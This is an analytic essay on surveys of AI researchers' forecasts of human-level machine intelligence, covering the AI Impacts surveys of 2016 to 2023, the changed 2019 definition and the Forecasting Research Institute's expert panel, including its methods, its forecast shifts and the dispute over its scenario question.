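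If the series of jobs causes the gap, putting it before the HLMI question should make the HLMI date decades later, and removing it from the FAOL version should make the FAOL date earlier. If the condition matters, dates should shift whenever it appears. If the gap depends on the words "task" and "occupation" regardless of context, respondents either understand the words differently or react to them differently. To find out which, organizers could show another group both questions on one page, with a note that any occupation counts as a task. People with no fixed view would probably bring their two dates together, while those who had read "task" more narrowly should move their HLMI date toward their FAOL date.

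The result would also settle whether Adamczewski was right to pool the two sets of answers. Pooling makes sense if they are two noisy measurements of one belief, but not if respondents were thinking of two different events.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The predicted dates also depend on whether a question asks for years (fixed-probabilities) or for probabilities (fixed-years). In 2023, the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years among people asked for years, and in 34 years among people asked for probabilities.

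The two groups had 875 and 837 people. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent to one form of the question, with equal odds, and used that form throughout the questionnaire. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI in the same month. The form of the question is therefore the only systematic difference between them, whereas the results of two separate surveys could also differ because different people took them or because news broke in between.

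The effect has gone in the same direction in every survey that tested it, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 figures come from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* by AI Impacts.

| Survey | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities | Wait shorter when asked for years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | 29% |
| 2019 | – | – | 43% |
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 37% |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 50% |

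The percentages for 2016 and 2019 are not quite comparable with the other two. They come from regressions, which estimate how much the form of the question changed individual answers after allowing for factors such as where respondents had studied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the effect as −0.34 on the logarithm of the number of years (p = 0.04). *Forecasting AI Progress*, the paper on the 2019 survey, gives −0.570 and describes the waits as 57% shorter. This is a mistake, because e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, which means the waits were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. *Forecasting AI Progress* also notes that none of its regression results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested. This matters less for the effect of question form than for the other effects, since the 2016 survey had already found it and the 2019 survey tested it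 again.

The raw answers from 2016 show the contradiction without any fitted curves. For several milestones, one group's median year happened to be a year for which the other group gave a probability. The table compares the two groups' answers for those milestones and years.

| Milestone | Years ahead | Chance, from people asked for years | Chance, from people asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
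| Truck driver automatable | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver automatable | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson automatable | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon automatable | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher automatable | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

If both groups had answered from the same beliefs, the last two columns would match. They match only for truck drivers ten years ahead, the nearest and most familiar case. Answers to one form of the question imply about a 50% chance that AI researchers' work will be automated within 50 years, while answers to the other imply a low chance.

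The form of the question also changes the size of the gap between predictions for tasks (HLMI) and jobs (FAOL). Among 2016 respondents who named years, the date with a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. Among those who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

Nobody has established why the form of the question matters so much. One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to whatever number a person starts from. Someone asked for a year may start at the present and move forward but stop too soon, which produces an early date. Someone asked for a probability may start at zero and also stop too soon, which produces a low probability and so implies a late date, and two people with the same outlook could therefore end up decades apart.

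The years printed in the question may also serve as anchors. A respondent without firm views might read "10, 20 and 40 years" as short, medium and long, and give low, middling and high probabilities to match. If the question offered 20, 50 and 100 years instead, the same person would give much the same probabilities, and so would appear to expect HLMI much later. The surveys don't test for this effect, because everyone asked for the probability of HLMI sees the same three years. The HLMI question does offer 40 years where the questions about jobs offer 50, but this is due to a mistake in 2016 that the organizers kept for consistency. A proper test would show different years to randomly chosen groups.

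The two forms also differ in their assumptions. Asking in how many years a milestone will have a 90% chance of being reached implies that the chance will eventually get that high. Respondents who doubt this can type "never", and some did, but the wording encourages them to give a number. Respondents asked for probabilities can enter 0%. This difference would affect remote milestones most, which fits the table, where the effect is small or absent for truck drivers' work and large for AI researchers' work. It can't be the only cause, since the answers also differ for shop assistants' work over a period of just 20 years.

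The effect also appears outside AI research. AI Impacts saw the same pattern in most of the questions it had tried out beforehand on paid online workers, and earlier research on forecasting had documented differences between the two forms. That research didn't clearly show which form is more accurate, so the organizers of the 2016 survey averaged the two, and later AI Impacts surveys did the same. The 24 years reported for HLMI in 2023 combines results of 17 and 34 years from the two forms. It would be the best estimate if the two forms erred by similar amounts in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they do. Researchers can test which form is more accurate by scoring the two groups' forecasts for the narrower milestones, many of which can be checked within a decade or so.

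Comparisons between surveys are safest when the questions take the same form. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their median of 2040 is best compared with 2057, the median among respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey who were also asked for years, rather than with that survey's combined forecast of 2061. Both figures are later than 2040, as one would expect from the AI Impacts survey's stricter definition.

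### The changed definition of 2019

The 2019 survey used a different definition of human-level machines, but did not randomly assign definitions to respondents. Baobao Zhang and several colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 survey, ran it to see how opinion had changed in three years. They received 524 responses from conference authors, a response rate of 20%. Most of the survey ran in September and October 2019, but a technical error had removed questions from some copies, so the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020. After the team dropped people who had skipped the forecasting questions or given impossible answers, 296 remained, of whom 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level machines.

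Zhang and her colleagues asked this new sample about "human-level machine intelligence", a milestone whose definition differs in nearly every part from that of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They also combined the answers differently.

| | AI Impacts, 2016 | New respondents, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Standard of comparison | Human workers | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
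| Cost | Machines must be cheaper | Not mentioned |
| Disruption of science | Assume there is none | Not mentioned |
| Years offered | 10, 20 and 40 | 10, 20 and 50 |
| How the forecasts were combined | Mean height of all curves | One curve built from the median k and median θ |

The new sample gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as the 2058 date the team got by applying its own method of combining forecasts to the 2016 data. But nearly every change in the definition makes the milestone easier to reach. Under the new definition, machines may fail at up to a tenth of the tasks, need only beat the median worker and may cost more than people do. Researchers whose views had stayed the same since 2016 should therefore have given an earlier date. Either respondents had come to expect slower progress and the easier definition hid the change, or they answered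 from a general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the details.

Answers from a second group might have shown which explanation was right. The team wrote again to all 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey and gave them the original definition of HLMI. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, as one would expect if researchers had become less bullish, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant overall. When the team tested the two forms of the question separately, the change was significant among people asked for probabilities (p = 0.03) but not among people asked for years (p = 0.86).

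The 16-year gap between 2060 and 2076 may not be due to the definition alone, because the team did not assign the definitions at random. The 49 people were those willing to answer twice, and their 2016 forecast was already slightly later than the whole sample's. Giving half of the new respondents the old definition would have measured the effect of the change in definition directly.

For these reasons, the 2019 date doesn't belong in the same series as the others. Respondents in 2019 may have expected slower progress but been asked about an easier target, which could produce a similar date. A chart showing 2061, 2060, 2060 and 2047 for the surveys of 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 could therefore make opinion look stable from 2016 to 2022 when it wasn't. AI Impacts also considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own, because wording affects the answers so strongly.

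The same problem affects the 2019 forecasts of narrower milestones. Zhang and her colleagues compared 18 of these with the 2016 forecasts and found that 13 had moved earlier. The predicted date for a machine-written bestseller, for example, was almost 25 years earlier. The 2016 forecasts were for when a leading laboratory could achieve a milestone, while the 2019 forecasts were for when someone would have achieved it and made it public. Zhang and her colleagues argue that because the 2019 target was harder, the earlier dates must reflect a change in people's beliefs.

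That would follow if nothing else in the question had made the forecasts earlier. But the team also changed the years offered to people who were asked for probabilities, from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. If respondents take their cue from the years they see, this change alone would make their forecasts earlier. People who answered both surveys and were asked for years instead provide a partial check, because their question did not change in this way. Their forecasts for the milestones became later (p = 0.041), but this group was small, and the harder target would also produce later dates.

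The 2019 wording helps explain why questions about tasks and questions about jobs produce different dates. It defined economically relevant tasks as those listed in O*NET, a widely used database of what current occupations require, so respondents had to think of tasks as parts of jobs. Like the FAOL question, it also left out the condition about disruption. If either feature were enough to produce the late FAOL dates, the 2019 forecast should have been well past 2100, but it was 2060. Unlike the FAOL question, the 2019 question did not make respondents name and date one of the last jobs to be automated, and its 90% threshold let them set aside the tasks they thought hardest. The gap is therefore more likely to come from respondents searching for the hardest case than from the mention of jobs alone.

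## How the predicted dates moved between surveys

The AI Impacts surveys mostly avoid the problem with the 2019 definition because the organizers hardly changed the wording. AI Impacts designed the 2022 survey to be "as similar to the 2016 one as practical" and added only a couple of questions. It kept the definitions, both forms of question and even the mistaken 40-year option for HLMI, and it wrote to authors from the same two conferences. The 2023 survey repeated almost everything, apart from what Grace describes as several minor edits that kept the task descriptions accurate.

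However, most of the respondents were new each time. A repeat survey can therefore show how the average opinion of recent conference authors changed, but not whether any individual changed their mind. If the average predicted date moves earlier, established researchers may have revised their views, or newcomers with different views may have joined the field.

The population surveyed changed substantially between surveys. The 2016 survey received 352 responses at a rate of 21%, which implies about 1,700 invitations. The 2022 survey received 738 responses at about 17%, which implies about 4,300. Those invitations went to a random half of the eligible authors, because AI Impacts split its address list equally with another survey. The pool of eligible authors had therefore grown about fivefold in six years. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had worked for five years in the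 area of AI they had been in longest, so many of the people who answered in 2023 were probably not yet in the field in 2016.

Newcomers and veterans seem to hold similar views on HLMI, which would make turnover matter less. Neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on the 2023 forecasts, although each comparison included only a little over 200 people.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

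The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, fourteen months later, the date was 2047.

The predicted wait, measured from the time of each survey, fell from 45 years to 37 and then to 24. The first two surveys were six years apart, so the wait would have fallen by six years even if researchers had kept predicting the same date. The passing of time therefore accounts for about six of the eight years in the first drop, but only about one of the 13 years in the second.

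To check whether the second drop could be sampling noise, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers at both ends and compares the means of the rest. They applied it only to the people asked for years, because the others never named a year for a 50% chance. The predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years, p = 0.0001), and the wait for FAOL was 37.5 years shorter (confidence interval 13 to 62 years, p = 0.005).

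The team ran 39 such tests, including those on single tasks and jobs. A strict correction for that many tests requires a p-value below about 0.0013, and only the HLMI result meets that threshold. Among people asked for probabilities, the aggregate HLMI forecast fell by a similar amount, from 46 years to 34. The drop in the HLMI forecast is therefore very unlikely to be noise.

The FAOL forecast is less steady. Its 50% date moved later by 28 years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then earlier by 48 years in the next survey. Far fewer people answered the question in the first two surveys than in the third, so some of this movement could be chance.

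Even for HLMI, only part of the curve moved earlier. The 10% date was later in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 one. Respondents in 2023 thought HLMI was more likely by mid-century than respondents in 2016 did, but less likely by 2025.

### The narrower tasks moved less

If researchers had simply come to expect faster progress, their predicted dates for concrete tasks should have moved earlier too. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, 32 were also in the 2022 survey. The dates moved earlier for 21 of these and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

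The predicted date for the typical task moved by one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL, but the difference is much smaller in proportion to the time remaining, because most of the tasks were expected much sooner to begin with. If respondents in 2022 expected a task in 2030 and respondents in 2023 expected it in 2029, the wait fell from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The waits for HLMI and FAOL both fell by about a third, somewhat more than the wait for the typical task.

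The comparison with 2016 is harder to reconcile with growing optimism about the speed of progress. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks with that survey, and the dates for 15 of them had moved later. The dates for three of the four jobs (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon) had also moved later, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. In 2016 the median respondent gave truck driving an even chance of being automatable within ten years. Seven years later, the aggregate forecast still put that even chance more than ten years away.

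Part of this pattern may come from the method. The curve fitted to each person's answers starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it can't represent a task that machines have already done. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks, whether or not it thought machines had mastered them. If respondents in 2016 expected a task to be done by 2021, the 2022 and 2023 surveys had to produce a later date, even if a machine had done it in 2019. The effect is largest for tasks that seemed close in 2016, and it can't explain the result for surgeons, whose work seemed decades from automation.

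Real disappointment probably explains some of the remaining change. Between 2016 and 2023, many of the nearer dates moved later and the most distant ones moved earlier, so the range of predicted dates narrowed. Researchers might answer this way if they had come to expect general systems that acquire many skills at once, rather than machines that pick up skills one at a time, from easy to hard. The surveys did not include a direct question about this.

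### Possible causes of the 2023 drop

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. If these systems changed researchers' minds, the predicted dates for language tasks should have moved most. The results for individual tasks roughly fit this. Among people asked to answer in years, the predicted wait became significantly shorter for seven of the 32 tasks and significantly longer for none. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. Five of the seven tasks involve language: writing a bestseller, answering questions that have no settled answer, answering open-ended factual questions, transcribing speech and translating speech in a new language. The wait for a bestseller fell most, by six years. The wait did not change significantly for any of the game-playing tasks, for folding laundry or for assembling LEGO. However,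 the wait for a robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometers also fell significantly, which does not fit the pattern.

The change also varied by job, with the predicted time until automation falling by about 22 years for AI researchers but hardly changing for truck drivers.

But GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already write fluent paragraphs, and the predicted HLMI date still barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Perhaps it mattered more that, after ChatGPT came out, researchers in every branch of AI used such a system themselves.

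The closest question in the published results offers little support for VentureBeat's report that many respondents were surprised by how fast AI was advancing. In 2023, 60% of respondents said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. That share was 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016, when the predicted date for HLMI was 14 years later than in 2023.

The four publication venues added in 2023 explain almost none of the drop in the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the two original conferences with the rest, and their 50% dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. Their dates for FAOL differed by about six years, a small part of the 48-year shift. A change in where respondents had studied couldn't explain the full 13-year drop for HLMI. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11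 years earlier than everyone else, so even if their share of the sample had risen from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

Public debate is harder to rule out as a cause of the earlier dates. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, leading researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and governments began to discuss regulation. Hearing repeatedly that human-level AI might be near could have led researchers to predict earlier dates. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, which suggests they did not simply adopt the public alarm, but they may still have become more inclined to think HLMI was close.

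ChatGPT also set off much of that debate, so two surveys 14 months apart can't separate the effect of what it showed AI could do from the effect of the attention it drew. Among the individual tasks, predictions shifted mostly for those involving language. This favors the first explanation, since the letters contained little about tasks such as transcribing speech, but it doesn't show how much of the 13-year shift came from each.

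### The task forecasts and what happened

Forecasts for the narrower tasks can be checked much sooner than forecasts for HLMI. The table compares five of the 2023 forecasts with the state of AI in December 2026. "By 2033" means that the aggregate forecast for the task was within ten years.

| Task, in the survey's words | 50% chance | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing" | By 2028 | Coding agents do jobs of this kind |
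| "find and patch a security flaw" in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | By 2033 | Agents find and exploit flaws in real software |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | By 2033 | An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 |
| "prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today" | About 2045 | AI systems have solved famous open problems |
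| From a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", "solve one" | About 2050 | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The last row is the most striking, because the aggregate forecast put an even chance about 27 years away and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after three. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the survey gave as examples of the kind of problem it meant. The task also required the AI to work "without more input from humans" once it had the list of problems, so the proof meets the full wording only if nobody guided the system.

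The same forecast put publishable mathematics about 22 years away. This task also had conditions, which were that the machine prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and come up with them itself. Proving a conjecture that a human stated in 1859 doesn't meet the second condition, however hard the proof. AI has done the proving, which looked like the hardest part, and how far it has met the rest depends on how much weight one gives to coming up with the theorem.

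Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' predicted wait for a machine-written bestseller fell by six years, but the predicted wait for publishable mathematics stayed the same among those asked to answer in years. They evidently did not take language models' success with prose as a sign that proofs would follow soon.

The security task involves both finding and patching vulnerabilities. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song writes that AI agents can now discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. She doesn't mention patching them, but writing a patch is programming, which coding agents already do. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, separate from the Olympiad for school students, but its problems have known solutions and are far easier than the open problems AI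 has since solved.

AI seems to have achieved all five tasks, wholly or in large part, before the year by which the forecast gave them a 50% chance. That doesn't make each forecast wrong, because an accurate forecaster should see about half of all events happen before their 50% dates. The 2023 curve for HLMI, whose 50% date is close to those of the two mathematics tasks, reached 10% in 2027. If the curves for the mathematics tasks have a similar shape, respondents as a group gave each of them perhaps a 10% chance of being achieved by now.

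The five tasks that AI achieved earlier than predicted are also weaker evidence than five independent cases would be. All five depended on how quickly the same kind of general-purpose system improved, so a forecaster who underestimated that pace would have predicted dates that were too late for all of them.

Forecasts that are too late are easier to identify than forecasts that are too early, because a task can count as feasible even if no laboratory chooses to do it. Once a laboratory does the task, it is clearly feasible, but if nobody has done it, laboratories may have failed or may never have tried. One task asks for a program that beats the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played, which is around 50,000 for the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million. No company has an obvious commercial reason to build a program that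 learns from so few games, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether the task is feasible.

The five tasks here are all done on a computer, where progress has been fastest. Other tasks in the survey, such as installing the electrical wiring in a new house from a one-sentence instruction, need capable robots. Judging the researchers' predictions fairly would require scoring all 39 tasks, including those AI cannot yet do, by rules set in advance.

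The mathematics results do refute the order in which researchers expected things to happen. The 2023 forecast put publishable theorems just before HLMI and the solution of a long-unsolved problem just after it. Respondents apparently thought research mathematics was about as hard for machines as everything else people do. Yet a machine helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while people still did many kinds of work better and more cheaply than machines.

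Researchers may have been right to link success in mathematics with HLMI, in which case HLMI is also much closer than 2047. Or mathematics may have been easier for machines than they assumed, possibly because a computer can check proofs and so give a system endless practice with reliable marking, which isn't possible for most human work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, favors the second kind of explanation in general terms, arguing that intelligence has repeatedly turned out, over the history of AI, to be not quite what people thought. If the second explanation is right, early success in mathematics should bring the HLMI date forward by less than the roughly 20 years by which the mathematics forecasts missed.

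The same essay suggests that opinion has moved a long way since 2023. Its author, who attended an AI safety event in October 2026, writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would call safely out of reach in the near future. That is one person's impression, but the 2023 respondents put six of the survey's 39 tasks more than ten years away, including wiring a house and writing a publishable machine learning paper. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after a decade in AI, writes that rapid advances keep surprising her however often she updates her predictions. Forecasters who err at random are surprised by slow progress as well as fast. If many of her colleagues share her experience, the field has been moving its dates earlier, but by too little each time.

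### The missing results from 2024

AI Impacts ran a further survey in 2024, which would show whether the 2023 drop lasted, but its results do not seem to have appeared. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked readers of an online forum for more recent surveys. Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon", and she was still promising them that October. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the most recent large expert survey they could cite was from 2023. Sandle describes the survey he covered in November 2026 as new, so it is probably not the 2024 one.

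The 2024 answers could help distinguish between explanations for the drop. If it reflected temporary excitement in 2023, the date should have moved back toward 2060. If researchers revised their forecasts once because of ChatGPT, the date should have stayed near 2047. A further fall would suggest that they were still adjusting to new developments. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction website, kept falling. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for the first general AI system went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. However, Metaculus uses its own definition, and anyone can take part.

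## A panel that questions the same experts repeatedly

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, but most of the respondents were new, so nobody could tell how much individual researchers had changed their minds. A panel survey avoids this problem by questioning the same people again. The outcomes of some forecasts also become known while the panel is still running, so the organizers can see who was right and what those people expect next. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

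The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel of AI experts.

### The panelists and their incentives

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, so it looked well beyond machine learning conferences. It calls each survey a wave, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three.

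| Group | Experts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors of various ages, authors of top-rated conference papers |
| Industry | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of American economists, attendees of conferences on the economics of AI |
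| Policy specialists | 119 | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI |

The institute also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. For comparison, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more practiced at forecasting than the average American.

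Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the four professional lists, or 7%, took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has focused heavily on risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the original invitees. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, the results hardly changed. The number of experts completing a survey also fell by 23% between the first two waves, then by only 4%.

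| Wave | When | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | AI progress in general |
| 2 | August–September 2025 | AI in science and medicine |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Adoption and social effects |
| 4 | November–December 2025 | AI research and development |
| 5–7 | Early 2026 | Security and geopolitics, economic effects, robotics |
| 8 | April–May 2026 | Arrival and long-term impact of AGI |
| 9 | May–June 2026 | Major risks |
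| 10 | June–July 2026 | Benefits |

Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each. The institute also offers prizes for accuracy. It scores yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports p can expect a score of

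q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Panelists get their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. This incentive is weaker for questions about the distant future, since a prize for a good forecast about 2040 is many years away.

### The main forecasts

For most quantities, panelists give a central estimate, a low estimate and a high estimate. They think there is a 25% chance that the result will be below the low estimate and a 25% chance that it will be above the high one. The table shows experts' central estimates from the first three waves, or their probabilities if the question asked for a probability.

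| Question | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% |
| U.S. ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Change in U.S. white-collar jobs, 2025 to 2030 | +2% | −4% to +5% |
| Share of sales of newly approved U.S. drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |
| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
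| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

The last column shows only how much experts differ from one another, but each expert is also unsure of their own estimate. To measure both kinds of variation, Murphy and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution. Its variance is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between people's average forecasts. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, uncertainty within individuals accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement between them for 51%, so about half of the variation would remain even if all the experts agreed on their central estimates.

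Profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs on every forecast that clearly measured AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone. Economists were not consistently more skeptical, or industry staff consistently more bullish, but the groups were so small that moderate differences could have gone undetected.

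Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and usually expected less progress when they disagreed. For instance, their median for driverless trips was 8%. Drug discovery was the exception, where the superforecasters' median was 45% and the experts' was 25%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons.

In Wave 8 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

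The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%), which puts even odds in the late 2050s. That is later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though HLMI also includes physical work and AI had advanced for another two and a half years by the time the panel answered. Part of the difference may arise because most panelists must agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years.

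### Whether panelists changed their minds

Wave 8 was also the first to repeat an earlier question. As in Wave 1, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Each panelist divided 100% among levels 5 to 10, which gives an expected level for each person.

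Among people who answered both times, about nine months apart, that average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed (7.18 to 7.25). The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

The average rose slightly, but individual answers moved in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one, which means they had become markedly less impressed. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small net rise but not these individual changes.

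Since the same people answered, turnover can't explain the rise, but being on the panel might have contributed to it. Panelists read background information about AI in every wave, which could have changed their views in ways that other experts' views didn't. The institute can't check whether the revisions improved the forecasts, because it considers the impact question too subjective ever to score.

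### The dispute over the three scenarios

Wave 1 described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow progress. The original paper reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

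*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objects to this, comparing it to an election forecast. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may be nearly certain to win, so the forecast doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because people judge the same facts differently. The average share she expects is

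0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

Her answer nearly matches the reported 23%, but she gives rapid progress less than half that probability. A colleague who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way would answer 23%. The share equals the probability of rapid progress only under special assumptions about how the panel will vote.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error it is the average share, 22.5%, while under absolute error it would be the median, which is 15% for this expert because she expects that share in nine futures out of ten. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who set out this problem in detail, doubts that many respondents made any such calculation. The scenario descriptions filled several pages, and the paper itself had conflated the share of panelists with the probability of the scenario. One superforecaster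 on the panel admitted making the same mistake. Nobody can now tell which question each person answered, so nobody can recover the original beliefs from the figures.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute still defended the question, arguing that people may never agree on which scenario came true, whereas it can count panelists' choices in 2030 and score the forecasts against them. It also pointed out that its main findings rested on many other questions. titotal accepted both points but replied that few of the 18 questions concerned AI progress as a whole, so readers were likely to quote this one. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel's future choices, which the institute could score.

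Bouchard originally complained that the survey had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, so respondents might treat that scenario as the minimum and raise their expectations. Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Connacher Murphy, one of the paper's authors, replied that the phrase "best matching" allowed people to choose the slow scenario even if they expected less progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

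AI progress in mathematics has since exceeded the slow scenario, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In one year, AI solved several famous open problems and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Household robots support Bouchard's argument better. He noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable one until 2032. But even if a scenario proves too modest, it may have influenced the panelists' answers. To measure that influence, the institute would have to give some panelists a version with a lower option.

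### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In later waves, panelists forecast what would happen if AI progress by 2030 matched the slow or rapid scenario. This avoids the confusion over vote shares, because they don't have to predict how anyone will choose. The table gives median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which cover Waves 9 and 10.

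| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| U.S. life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts expect rapid progress to bring more danger and longer lives, but they doubt it would make people much more satisfied. The world average on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction was 5.44 in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1 under any scenario.

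Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts are most useful to officials when they show how a decision would change the outcome. These forecasts do that only in part, because they compare worlds with different rates of AI progress but don't show which policies would lead to either world or make rapid progress safer.

### Early results

Several early outcomes have come sooner than the panel expected. In Wave 4, panelists forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33%, so the final result for 2026 can't be lower than that.

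The miss is large in percentage terms but small in number of problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% corresponds to about two. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model only from three to five.

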